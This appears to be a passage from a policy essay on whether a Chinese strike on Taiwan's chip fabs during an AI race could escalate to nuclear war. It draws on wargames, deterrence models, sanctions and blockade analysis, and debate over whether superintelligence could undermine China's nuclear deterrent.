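China's gamble partly succeeded in three of these games and in another three ended in a catastrophe that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. Even the attacks on Taiwanese troops would have killed about 80,000 to 350,000 civilians, because so many people live near any likely battlefield on the island.

The United States started the nuclear war in the sixth game. The American team had lost many ships and aircraft in the first week and wrongly thought it was losing the war. It fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, which would probably have immediately killed at least 10 million people. China still had enough missiles to attack the United States, and it destroyed Honolulu. The American team then let China keep part of Taiwan.

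Cancian concludes that the best nuclear response to a Chinese nuclear attack is a limited one against Chinese troops or landing ships. The evidence for this is thin, because an American team tried it in only one game, Game 5. In that game, China came close to using more nuclear weapons and stopped only when the Americans promised not to recognise Taiwanese independence. The case for preparing acceptable ceasefire terms in advance is stronger, because the outcomes of so many games depended on them.

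### How China teams reacted to losing nuclear weapons

The games gave little reason to fear that conventional attacks would push China into using its nuclear weapons. American teams bombed targets on the mainland, sank missile submarines and accidentally destroyed some nuclear warheads while attacking conventional missiles. In one game the Americans deliberately attacked every Chinese nuclear submarine and bomber they could reach. No China team seriously considered a nuclear response to any of this, because each thought it had enough weapons left.

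Forbidding American attacks on mainland China didn't prevent nuclear use either. Games 6, 9 and 13 had this restriction, and all three involved nuclear use.

Cancian therefore recommends that American war plans accept more risk in attacking the mainland. One reason for caution is that a team playing China in a war game could see on a board how many warheads it had left and how ready they were, while real leaders with damaged radars and broken communications could not. Their uncertainty makes this kind of escalation dangerous.

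The other reason is Game 10, which the report's main text counts among the games in which the United States retaliated against Chinese cities. In the game-by-game record, China attacked American cities first, after the United States had used conventional weapons against China's early-warning systems and ignored a 24-hour ultimatum. China had already used nuclear weapons at sea by then, so the attacks on its early-warning systems didn't start the nuclear war, but they may have helped make it much worse.

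Game 11 also suggests that a precaution can look like a threat. The American team moved nuclear bombs to Japan on the tenth day of the war. Five days later, China attacked every air base in Japan with nuclear weapons, the only such attack on Japan by a China team.

### Where other studies disagree

In one of two exercises that CNAS (2023) ran, the China team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after US attacks on mainland China. One exercise can't show that this is likely, but it does show that the CSIS–MIT result on mainland attacks doesn't always hold. Neither China team saw a need to use nuclear weapons early, though both made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out.

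Analysts also disagree about whether China would use nuclear weapons against ships. Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's study of China's nuclear buildup, *Atomic Strait* (2023), has argued that American ships would be a tempting target because China could hope that Washington wouldn't respond in kind. Only one team in the CSIS–MIT wargames tried it. Conventional missiles were already sinking ships, and because China's nuclear missiles couldn't follow a moving target, the team had to use 48 large warheads to be sure of hitting one group of ships.

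The length of the war may also explain a disagreement within Project Atom, for which CSIS asked five experts to write competing strategies for managing escalation with China. In the introduction, Williams argues that the United States may need to rely more on nuclear weapons, partly because it could run out of some long-range missiles within a week and would need about two years to build more. One of the five experts, Adam Mount, disagrees and warns that relying on nuclear weapons would make American threats less credible and a crisis less stable.

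The CSIS–MIT games seem to support Mount. American teams ran out of their best anti-ship missiles within days, but none used nuclear weapons as a substitute. However, most of the games ended within about five weeks, and a shortage might matter more in a year-long war. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), which used two exercises to study a long war, found that such a war could make limited nuclear use appealing to China and difficult for the United States to manage. Williams, Albertson and colleagues acknowledge in *Project Atom 2025* that the Northrop Grumman Corporation supported Project Atom. This may be relevant because the company builds America's new nuclear bomber and is developing its new land-based nuclear missile.

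The most optimistic finding about controlling a nuclear war comes from the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, which concludes from an exercise set in 2030 that the two sides could avoid a large nuclear exchange. The organisers designed the scenario to turn nuclear after three weeks, so it can't show whether a war would become nuclear. In AI simulations the Heritage Foundation ran afterwards, a limited nuclear war could settle into a fragile standoff. One exercise and some simulations are weak grounds for confidence when three of the eight CSIS–MIT games with nuclear attacks ended in the destruction of cities.

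### How far to trust the games

These games do not show that a war over Taiwan has about a 50 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. The CSIS–MIT organisers told players to think mainly about military usefulness and approved every request for nuclear use, whereas real leaders would probably refuse some. Many players were still reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and some China teams never put warheads on their missiles.

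The pressure on the China teams came partly from the organisers' model of conventional war, in which the invasion tended to succeed at first and then fail. If a real invasion succeeded quickly, Chinese leaders would not face defeat, and the Americans might instead be tempted to use nuclear weapons. There was also no separate Taiwanese team that could decide to surrender. Only about a quarter of the players on the China teams were experts on China, and several of those experts thought Beijing would find a nuclear attack on Taiwan abhorrent.

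Wargames are better at showing what could happen, and which arguments persuade experienced people under pressure, than at showing how likely a nuclear war is. Matthew Cancian writes that the path from a conventional war to a global nuclear one surprised the designers as well as the players. Their surprise should make anyone less confident that such a war can be controlled, whatever the true odds are.

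None of these games began with an attack on the fabs alone. *Nuclear Escalation Control in a Taiwan Strait Crisis* (Yamamoto, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that comes somewhat closer, because it dealt with nuclear threats and pressure short of war, but it wasn't about chips. Cancian thinks nuclear use is less likely in a blockade or a missile campaign than in an invasion. That seems right for a strike on the fabs, which would not leave a Chinese army stranded on the island. China would also have achieved its aim once the fabs were destroyed, so it could offer a ceasefire the same day.

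### What an AI motive would change

A ceasefire might not last if China had attacked because it feared American superintelligence. The settlements in the games dealt with troops, prisoners and Taiwan's status, and both sides could see whether soldiers were leaving. But American data centres would keep running after a ceasefire, and Chinese leaders would have no more reason than before to trust a promise that the United States wouldn't use superintelligence against them.

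To feel safe, China's leaders would need a limit on American AI that they could check, perhaps with inspectors in the largest data centres. An American president would have to agree to this with a government that had just destroyed his country's main source of chips. He might do so to avoid a nuclear war, but probably not in the first few weeks.

A pause in the fighting would also help whichever side was ahead in AI. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were six months from superintelligence, they might reject a six-month truce or use it to prepare another attack. With the fabs already destroyed, the next useful targets would be data centres in the United States. Attacking them would be far more dangerous than the strike on the fabs, because it would hit American territory. Williams cites a study by the analyst Matthew Kroenig in which a conventional attack on the American homeland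 is one of the situations that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons first.

Still, a state fighting over its future position gains nothing if the war destroys it. A general whose army is running out of food has days to decide, but losing an AI race would usually hurt a country over years, so its leaders would have time to try smuggling chips, stealing designs or negotiating. An AI motive would therefore probably make the war harder to end but give China less reason to use a nuclear weapon in the first weeks. This would no longer hold if Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was very close, especially if they also expected it to let the United States destroy their nuclear forces.

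If the United States were losing the AI race and bombed Chinese data centres, the war would instead start with an attack on the Chinese mainland. China teams tolerated attacks on the mainland in the CSIS–MIT war games, but only after they had started a war themselves. A surprise attack in peacetime could look like the start of an attempt to destroy China's government or its nuclear forces.

### Whether the attack would look limited

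A strike on the fabs alone could at first look like the start of an invasion, which would probably also begin with missiles. The best evidence that no invasion was coming would be the absence of a landing fleet, which China would need weeks to assemble. In the CSIS–MIT games, China began mobilising 30 days before the invasion. If China attacked the fabs during a large naval exercise, that evidence would be much less clear.

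Leaving Taiwan's airfields, radars and missile batteries alone would make it more believable that China did not plan to invade, because no sensible commander would spare them just before an invasion. But those radars and batteries would help Taiwan shoot down missiles aimed at the fabs. Destroying them first would let more missiles through but make the attack look like the start of an invasion.

Even if Washington understood that China had finished attacking, it might not regard the damage as limited. A Chinese planner could sincerely consider the attack small, since it hit only a few industrial sites and no American bases. But the United States would have lost most of its supply of new AI processors, and probably some of its citizens, because American equipment makers have engineers working in Taiwan's fabs. An American president could see the attack as one of the most damaging the country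 had ever suffered.

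## What retaliation would accomplish

American retaliation for a strike on Taiwan's fabs would not rebuild them. Threatening nuclear war might protect the supply of chips by deterring an attack, but carrying out the threat after an attack would start a nuclear war without ending the chip shortage. Chinese leaders can work this out, so they have reason to doubt the threat.

### Working backwards

A small game shows the difficulty. China either strikes the fabs or refrains. If it strikes, the United States can do nothing, respond with conventional weapons and sanctions, or respond with nuclear weapons. The values in the table are invented.

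| Outcome | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Strike, no response | 10 | −50 |
| Strike, conventional response | 6 | −43 |
| Strike, nuclear response | −990 | −1,050 |

Losing the fabs does the United States 50 units of harm. A conventional response adds 3 units of harm but brings 10 units of benefit, for instance by making a second attack less likely.

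Solving such a game starts with the last decision. Once China has struck, the president's possible payoffs are −50, −43 and −1,050, so he picks the conventional response, which gives him −43. China's leaders foresee this and strike, because striking gives them 6 and holding back gives them 0. The nuclear threat would have stopped them if they had believed it, but they don't, because nuclear war is by far the president's worst option.

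Even the conventional response is believable only because of its benefits, which are worth 10. Without them, it would leave the United States with a payoff of −53, and the president would do better to do nothing.

The president could try to give up the choice by committing in advance to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* mentions a prior commitment to massive retaliation as one way to protect American AI projects from attack, but calls the strategy risky. A president can break a public promise, and an automatic system that launched missiles whenever the fabs went offline might launch them after an earthquake.

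### Leaving something to chance

Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote about the Berlin garrison, had a different answer. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown himself and his companion, she won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, she has more reason to worry, because it could tip over even though neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

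A president who fights a limited war can raise the risk of nuclear war without ever deciding to start one. He sends ships and aircraft to Taiwan, puts forces on alert and perhaps bombs some missile launchers, which makes the false alarms and desperate gambles described in the previous section more likely. Chinese leaders then have to fear nuclear war even if they are sure the president would never choose it.

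That fear is enough to prevent a strike if

K + q·N > s·V

where

- K is what the conventional response would cost China.
- q is the chance that the strike would end in nuclear war, allowing for the possibility that the United States wouldn't fight at all.
- N is what nuclear war would cost China.
- s is the chance that the strike would save China from losing the AI race.
- V is what avoiding that loss is worth to China's leaders.

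Take K as 4, N as 1,000 and s as 0.2. If V is 50, the strike is worth 10 to China's leaders, and a chance of nuclear war above 0.6 per cent is enough to stop them. If V is 1,000, the strike is worth 200 and the chance has to be above 19.6 per cent. (The earlier calculation gave 45 per cent for leaders who thought losing the race as bad as nuclear war, because it assumed a much better chance that the attack would succeed.)

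These numbers are invented too, and nobody can measure V or q. But the two cases differ only in what Chinese leaders believe about losing the race, so the same American forces and resolve would deter them in one case but not in the other.

Conventional punishment makes much difference only to the less desperate government. If the punishment, K, doubles to 8, the chance of nuclear war needed to deter an attack falls from 0.6 to 0.2 per cent for that government (V = 50), but only from 19.6 to 19.2 per cent for the more desperate one (V = 1,000).

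The president would also share the risk of nuclear war. In the game, a conventional response leaves the United States 7 points better off than doing nothing. If nuclear war would leave it 1,000 points worse off, he should accept at most a 0.7 per cent chance of one. That is just enough to deter the leaders who value the race at 50, but deterring the others would require 28 times as much risk. He might still run a much larger risk than he intended, since neither government can calculate the odds or fully control them. A Chinese leader would have to consider that possibility, which is the best reason to think that Schelling's threat could work against a desperate government.

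The threat has one clear advantage over a promise of massive retaliation. If China strikes anyway, the president can carry out the threat and still probably avoid nuclear war.

### What each response could do

Retaliation could serve five purposes: punishing China, stopping further attacks, restoring the balance in AI, forcing China to accept terms, and keeping American promises to other countries credible. The entries below are rough judgements.

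| Response | Punish | Stop further attacks | Restore the AI balance | Force terms | Protect other promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Yes, over months | Hardly | A little | Possibly | Somewhat |
| Blockade of China | Yes, over months | Hardly | Hardly | Possibly, in a long war | Somewhat |
| Defence of Taiwan | A little | Partly | No | A little | Yes |
| Strikes on Chinese fabs | Yes | Hardly | Yes, over years | Possibly | Uncertain |
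| Strikes on Chinese data centres | Yes | Hardly | Yes, quickly | Possibly | Uncertain |
| Nuclear use | Yes | Possibly, at enormous risk | Only by ruining both countries | Possibly, at enormous risk | Probably not |

### Sanctions

The most painful sanctions would target China's banks. Chinese companies settle 77 per cent of the country's $6.8 trillion foreign trade in foreign currencies, mainly dollars and euros. If Washington and its allies barred the largest Chinese banks from handling those currencies, many exporters couldn't collect payment and many importers couldn't pay. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis* (2023), a report by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, estimates that this would immediately put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at risk. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies could also try to freeze China's foreign reserves, which stood at $3.3 trillion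 and aren't part of that estimate.

The United States couldn't do most of this alone. It bought about an eighth of the goods that China exported in 2023 ($427 billion of $3.38 trillion), according to a Hoover Institution report by Hugo Bromley and Eyck Freymann. Its allies would have to join in, and they would already be suffering. In the war scenario modelled by Bloomberg Economics, the European Union loses 10.9 per cent of GDP in the first year, Japan 14.7 per cent and South Korea 23 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for China. Sanctions alone would do less damage, because lost chips and disrupted shipping cause part of these losses, but few governments would want to add to them.

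Nearly all the officials and experts in the Atlantic Council project expected sanctions if China seized Taiwan by force, but they agreed less about what else would trigger sanctions. A missile strike on the fabs is an unclear case because it is plainly an act of war but not a seizure of Taiwan. Some European governments might argue that the attack was already over and that sanctions would only deepen the recession.

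China would also retaliate, and could restrict exports of critical goods and the activities of foreign investors, according to a South China Morning Post report on a 2024 follow-up study by the same two organisations. Bloomberg Economics leaves Chinese minerals and magnets out of its estimate of American losses, although China would probably ban their export immediately in a war. In the follow-up study, the Atlantic Council expects China's payment networks to grow and give Beijing more ways to reduce the effect of Western sanctions.

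Sanctions are still worth threatening. They don't require the United States to fire missiles at China, and a president can lift them as part of a deal. But they work slowly, and losing the fabs would cause much of the same economic harm anyway. A further loss of a few points might not deter a Chinese government that had already accepted an 8.9 per cent fall in GDP, which is Bloomberg's figure for a blockade of Taiwan.

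### A blockade of China

The US Navy could instead stop China-bound oil tankers far from the Chinese coast, at narrow passages such as the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), this could do ruinous damage to China's economy, but only in a long war over vital interests and with the support of important countries in the region.

A naval blockade of China's oil imports would take months to have an effect. China had about 1.4 billion barrels of crude in storage in late 2025, in theory enough to replace all its imports for 120 days. *China's Strait of Hormuz Oil Security and Escalation Playbook* (Collins, 2026) estimates that refiners could use only 60 to 90 days' worth of imports before they had to cut production to protect minimum stocks. That usable stock would last about three to four months if the blockade stopped the roughly 8 million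 barrels a day that China imports by ship, because the pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan would stay open. The reserves may now be smaller, since China was already drawing on them in the spring of 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off much of its supply from the Gulf.

China could also adapt. Collins lists ways to stretch supplies, such as bringing in oil by rail and mixing methanol made from coal into petrol. According to The Diplomat (2018), he had earlier concluded that a distant blockade would probably fail and that China's armed forces would always have enough fuel. In *No Oil for the Lamps of China?* (2008), Collins and Murray also thought that a blockade probably couldn't cut off China's energy in a limited war.

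Past blockades are a further reason for doubt. In work presented at the Hoover Institution, Bromley and Freymann studied five distant blockades by the British navy between 1770 and 1945. They found that such blockades rarely succeed, because neutral countries can make large profits by getting around them. American exports to Sweden rose from $2 million in the first two months of 1914 to $24 million in the same months of 1915, as neutral countries resold goods to blockaded Germany. Britain had to choose between tolerating the trade and antagonising the neutrals. An American blockade would create the same problem with India, Indonesia and many others.

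Other historians think blockades are more effective. An article from NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that they could be decisive in a long war, once civilians can no longer support the fighting forces. The two views are compatible if the war lasts for years, but the AI race behind a war over the fabs might end sooner. An oil blockade would also do little to Chinese AI, since Chinese power stations burn mostly coal and hardly any oil.

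### Preventing a second strike

After the first attack, China could strike whatever it had missed, including packaging plants and power lines, as well as any new machines that TSMC tried to install. American ships, aircraft and air-defence missiles could make further strikes harder and force China to accept a wider war if it continued.

The president would have a reason to send these forces even after deterrence had failed, so a threat to send them is credible under backward induction. Sending them would also put Americans where a second Chinese strike might kill them, which creates the kind of shared risk Schelling described. Of all the responses, this one best combines a real benefit with a risk China would have to fear.

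The benefit of retaliation depends on how much is left to protect. If China destroyed nearly all of Taiwan's leading-edge fabs, American forces might have to guard building sites for the three to five years that recovery could take, and TSMC's customers might prefer to pay for new fabs in Arizona. The president would then be defending Taiwan for its people and its political future rather than for its chips.

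### Restoring the balance in AI

If China struck Taiwan's fabs to narrow the gap in computing power, the United States could retaliate to try to widen it again. In the earlier estimate for 2026, destroying the fabs at the start of the year left the United States ahead by 5.4 to 1 at year's end. If American forces had also stopped all of Huawei's production, the ratio would have been 8.2 to 1. If they had instead destroyed half the computing power in China's data centres and left its fabs alone, it would have been about 8 to 1. Either attack would have roughly restored the ratio expected if China had not struck and had kept importing chips.

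This kind of retaliation matters more to a desperate government than punishment does, because it reduces the chance that the strike will work. Suppose China's leaders expect this response and lower their estimate of s from 0.2 to 0.05. With V at 1,000, the chance of nuclear war needed to deter them falls from 19.6 to 4.6 per cent. Sanctions would have to cost China 154, nearly 40 times the original K, to have the same effect.

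Bombing Shanghai's fabs would also be much more dangerous than guarding Taiwan's. China teams in the CSIS–MIT wargames tolerated conventional attacks on the mainland, but those attacks were part of a war over an invasion. A campaign against China's AI industry might convince its leaders that Washington meant to keep China permanently weak, which was their reason for attacking Taiwan's fabs. They might then attack data centres in the United States.

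If the United States were still ahead by 5 to 1, its president might see no need for any of this. He could rely instead on the peaceful measures described earlier, such as buying up South Korean memory. If American companies then won the race anyway, China would have suffered a deep recession for nothing. Announcing these measures in advance would reduce s without threatening anyone, although Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could carry them out quickly.

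### Forcing China to accept terms

After a strike, Washington might demand that China pay compensation, promise no further attacks or accept limits on its own AI. Such a demand is harder to enforce than a warning. A government can deter an attack by threatening to respond and then waiting, but to make another government do something, it usually has to keep up pressure until that government gives in.

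Sanctions and blockades suit this purpose because the president can offer to lift them. But if the two countries are also fighting, the risk of nuclear war builds up while he waits. If the war had a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear each week, the total risk would reach about 12 to 16 per cent in the three to four months a blockade would take to use up China's oil stocks. The president in the game could justify a total risk of less than 1 per cent.

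China also can't restore the factories it has destroyed. Its most useful concessions would concern the future, such as letting the factories be rebuilt or opening Chinese data centres to inspectors. China would probably demand inspectors in American data centres in return.

### Whether a nuclear response would be disproportionate

American policy doesn't rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The 2018 and 2022 Nuclear Posture Reviews both allowed nuclear use in extreme circumstances, including non-nuclear strategic attacks on allies or partners, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. The 2018 review gives attacks on a partner's infrastructure as an example, which could describe an attack on the fabs. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new review and thought the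 policy from Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that officials reaffirmed the policy in August.

Nuclear retaliation isn't sensible just because policy permits it. A strike on the fabs would probably kill thousands of people at most, since only a limited number work at these few sites at any one time. A nuclear attack on a Chinese city could kill hundreds of thousands, and China could then do the same to the United States. The president would be risking American cities to avenge factories that the United States could replace within about five years. Retaliation so out of proportion to the attack seems morally excessive, and for much the same reason Chinese leaders would find the threat hard to believe beforehand, so it fails as a strategy.

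A nuclear attack on a remote military target would kill fewer people, and the threat of one would be slightly more credible. But such an attack would accomplish little that conventional weapons couldn't, since American missiles can destroy airfields, ports, fabs and data centres without nuclear warheads. Nuclear weapons make the most military difference against deep bunkers and missile silos, but attacking those would look like an attempt to disarm China.

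The law of armed conflict uses "proportionality" in a narrower sense. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the attack's military advantage, regardless of the original wrong. *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy* (Sagan and Weiner, 2021) argues that some nuclear attacks on military targets could be lawful under this rule, but that attackers also have a duty of precaution, which means using conventional weapons or the smallest nuclear weapon that would work. *The Nuclear Necessity Principle* (Lewis and Sagan, 2016) had already proposed that presidents promise never to use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could reliably destroy. That promise would rule out nearly every nuclear response to a strike on the fabs.

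Sagan and Weiner also consider it illegal to attack civilians in reprisal, that is, in response to an enemy's own violation of the law. A 1977 treaty bans such reprisals, but the United States has never ratified it. Sagan and Weiner cite American statements as evidence that Washington accepts the ban, but New Paradigms Forum's *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* argues that those statements contain no legal views. Even if that is right, it shows only that American law might permit an attack on Chinese civilians, not that one would help.

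Conventional attacks on Chinese fabs also raise legal problems. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, applies the same rules to nuclear and conventional attacks, according to documents in the Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*. One of them, a 2015 paper, treats industry that matters only for its tax revenue as normally civilian, but acknowledges that some lawyers disagree. An American lawyer could defend bombing a fab that made chips for Chinese missiles. Defending an attack meant to slow Chinese AI would require much the same argument that China had used for bombing TSMC.

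### Whether doing nothing would invite more attacks

The usual argument for retaliating anyway is that China would otherwise learn that it can gain from attacks. Even if retaliation couldn't save the fabs, it might deter China from attacking something else.

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a country's reputation for resolve affects how other countries behave. Air University's book review *Fighting for Credibility* explains that most policymakers believe this reputation matters, while several scholars think it has no effect. Daryl Press's finding that leaders mainly judge an opponent's present power and interests supports the sceptics.

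Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree with them. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, they report that countries that back down are more likely to face new challenges and countries that stand firm face fewer. This is hard to establish from history, because a country losing power may both back down more often and attract more challengers. Still, their finding is direct evidence that failing to respond can lead to new challenges.

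A scholar they had criticised replied in War on the Rocks that her study tested the narrower claim that failing to carry out one threat makes a country's later threats ineffective. Both findings could be true. After an unanswered strike on the fabs, China might be more willing to test the United States again, but still believe that it would defend Japan, where it has a treaty commitment and tens of thousands of troops.

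More recently, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of several books, described a growing consensus that reputation matters and that the important question is when. It should matter most when the same countries face each other again over the same issue, as China and the United States would after a strike on Taiwan. A failure to respond would therefore increase the risk of a second Chinese attack on the island more than any other risk.

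The effect on allies is less clear. Joshua Byun, a political scientist interviewed by the Cato Institute, used survey data to challenge the idea that American promises are credible only if the United States has a reputation for resolve. His evidence includes public opinion in allied countries after the United States withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021. But surveys of the public don't show what defence ministers think, and Afghanistan mattered far less to Japan and South Korea than Taiwan does.

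Japan and South Korea already have cause for concern. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* points out that the 2026 US National Defense Strategy contains no explicit commitment to extend deterrence to allies. If the United States did nothing after losing its main source of AI chips, their officials could reasonably wonder what it would fight for.

This is a good argument for sanctions and for sending forces to defend Taiwan, but a poor one for nuclear retaliation, because none of this research shows that a more destructive response earns a better reputation. American aircraft would fly from Japanese bases, and Japan would be among the first places China attacked in return. A Japanese prime minister might be more frightened by an ally that started a nuclear war over factories than by one that did too little.

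## Whether superintelligence would undo mutual assured destruction

How much risk a losing power would take depends largely on whether it expects its nuclear deterrent to survive superintelligence. Suppose the United States is winning. If China could still destroy American cities afterwards, no president could safely invade China or overthrow its government, so China would lose wealth and influence but keep its independence. But if superintelligence let the United States destroy or block China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders might think waiting was worse than war. An essay from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, adds that losing deterrence in this way would be dangerous whoever won, because governments would take great risks to keep their ability to strike back.

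In the previous section's invented example, leaders who valued avoiding defeat in the race at 50 would attack the fabs only if they put the chance of nuclear war below 0.6 per cent. Leaders who valued it at 1,000 would accept a chance of up to 19.6 per cent. Suppose that 50 is the right value if China's deterrent survives and 1,000 is right if it doesn't. Leaders who saw a 10 per cent chance of losing the deterrent would then accept a 2.5 per cent risk of nuclear war, about four times what they would accept if they were sure it would survive. If they saw a 50 per cent chance of losing it, they would accept a 10.1 per cent risk.

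### What a surviving arsenal would protect

North Korea is the usual example of a weak country that nuclear weapons keep safe. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet have little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview about a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Nikita Lalwani.

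In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. Superintelligence might make the United States much stronger, but it wouldn't make Americans more willing to risk a nuclear strike on a city such as Los Angeles.

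An intact nuclear arsenal wouldn't protect everything China wants. Fearon thinks AGI could help armies take or hold marginal territory, sometimes even against a nuclear power. Better American drones and missiles might make an invasion of Taiwan hopeless, and a Chinese leader who had staked his reputation on unification could see that as a disaster even if nobody threatened the mainland.

A superintelligence might also get around nuclear deterrence, for instance by manipulating Chinese politics. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of pressure could appear, but points out that sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

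Nuclear weapons might also fail to deter a superintelligence that no government controlled. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists this loss of control as a third danger of the race, along with losing the race and starting a war. A Chinese leader who feared it would have a reason to slow American AI even if his missiles were safe, but he would have the same reason to slow China's AI.

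### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that superintelligence would probably give its owner enough of an advantage to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. To do this to China, the United States would have to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time.

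Submarines are the harder target. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that detect a submarine's wake. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent case that this could work. He also suggests using lasers on satellites, which could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But the lasers need clear weather and wakes are detectable only in certain conditions, so Pimpale thinks the United States would also need underwater drones to keep track of the submarines.

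China could make its missile submarines much harder to track by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It could also keep the submarines close to home, where Chinese ships could hunt for American drones. Fearon passes on a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Qinghai, a large inland lake. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

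That forecast may be too confident in China's case. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines similarly have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine. But a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, giving the launcher time to travel only 10 kilometres.

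Most of the countermeasures are cheap. China can hide launchers in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. It can also move launchers at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in both conditions. In a crisis, China could attack the satellites, although that might convince Washington that a nuclear attack was coming.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

With good enough missile defences, the United States wouldn't have to find every enemy nuclear weapon. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. But if the remaining three missiles had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed three cities. Defending the United States is also much harder than defending Israel, because the country is far larger and the missiles would arrive at about 20 times the speed of sound.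 Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale says AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and considers a case where interceptors cost $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million. But that would require the cost of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same as a missile.

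Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. In the accounts he uses, from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies' production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives some reason to think parts could become cheaper. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

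The comparison also leaves out an advantage for China. Only a fraction of orbiting interceptors would be near China when it launched its missiles, so the United States would need many interceptors for each missile. China could add decoys that cost far less than interceptors.

A threatened state could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of kilometres to an American port, and Fearon suspects it is doing so partly because it worries about American missile defence. He also thinks a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, the way drug gangs smuggle drugs.

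### Attacking the command system

The United States could try to block the order to fire China's missiles instead of attacking the missiles themselves. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to undermine mutual assured destruction, because software that finds flaws in other software could help attackers enter military networks. Even delaying the order might give American forces time to find more launchers.

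Governments protect these networks more carefully than almost any others. They can keep the most important computers disconnected from outside networks, use several kinds of communication, and put command posts in bunkers 700 metres underground. The attacker would also have to stay inside the network undetected. If China discovered the intrusion, it could conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

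Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if it detected that the leadership was gone. China isn't known to have either arrangement, and its leaders have traditionally kept tight control over nuclear weapons. A successful attack on China's command system might therefore be more likely to prevent retaliation than one on Britain's, unless China has made secret preparations.

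Even Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a warning system outright, though he thinks it could confuse or delay one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could attack command posts very quickly. That speed would help more against radars and mobile headquarters than against deep bunkers.

### Weapons nobody has invented

Superintelligence might also invent something that existing defences can't stop. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Oscar Delaney of IAPS considers tiny drones that set off explosions to jam the missiles' launch mechanisms. He thinks such an attack would be unlikely to work completely and might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

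Nobody can rule out an invention that nobody has thought of. Fearon objects that nobody can plan for a superintelligence assumed to have any power consistent with physics. He suggests asking what it still couldn't do. For example, it couldn't predict which road a launcher would take if the crew chose by tossing a coin in private. It would also need people, factories and armed forces to turn a design into thousands of working weapons.

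AI could also help the defender. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, and calls it a possible "fog of war machine". A Chinese AI a few months behind the American one could still design good decoys.

### How reliable a first strike would have to be

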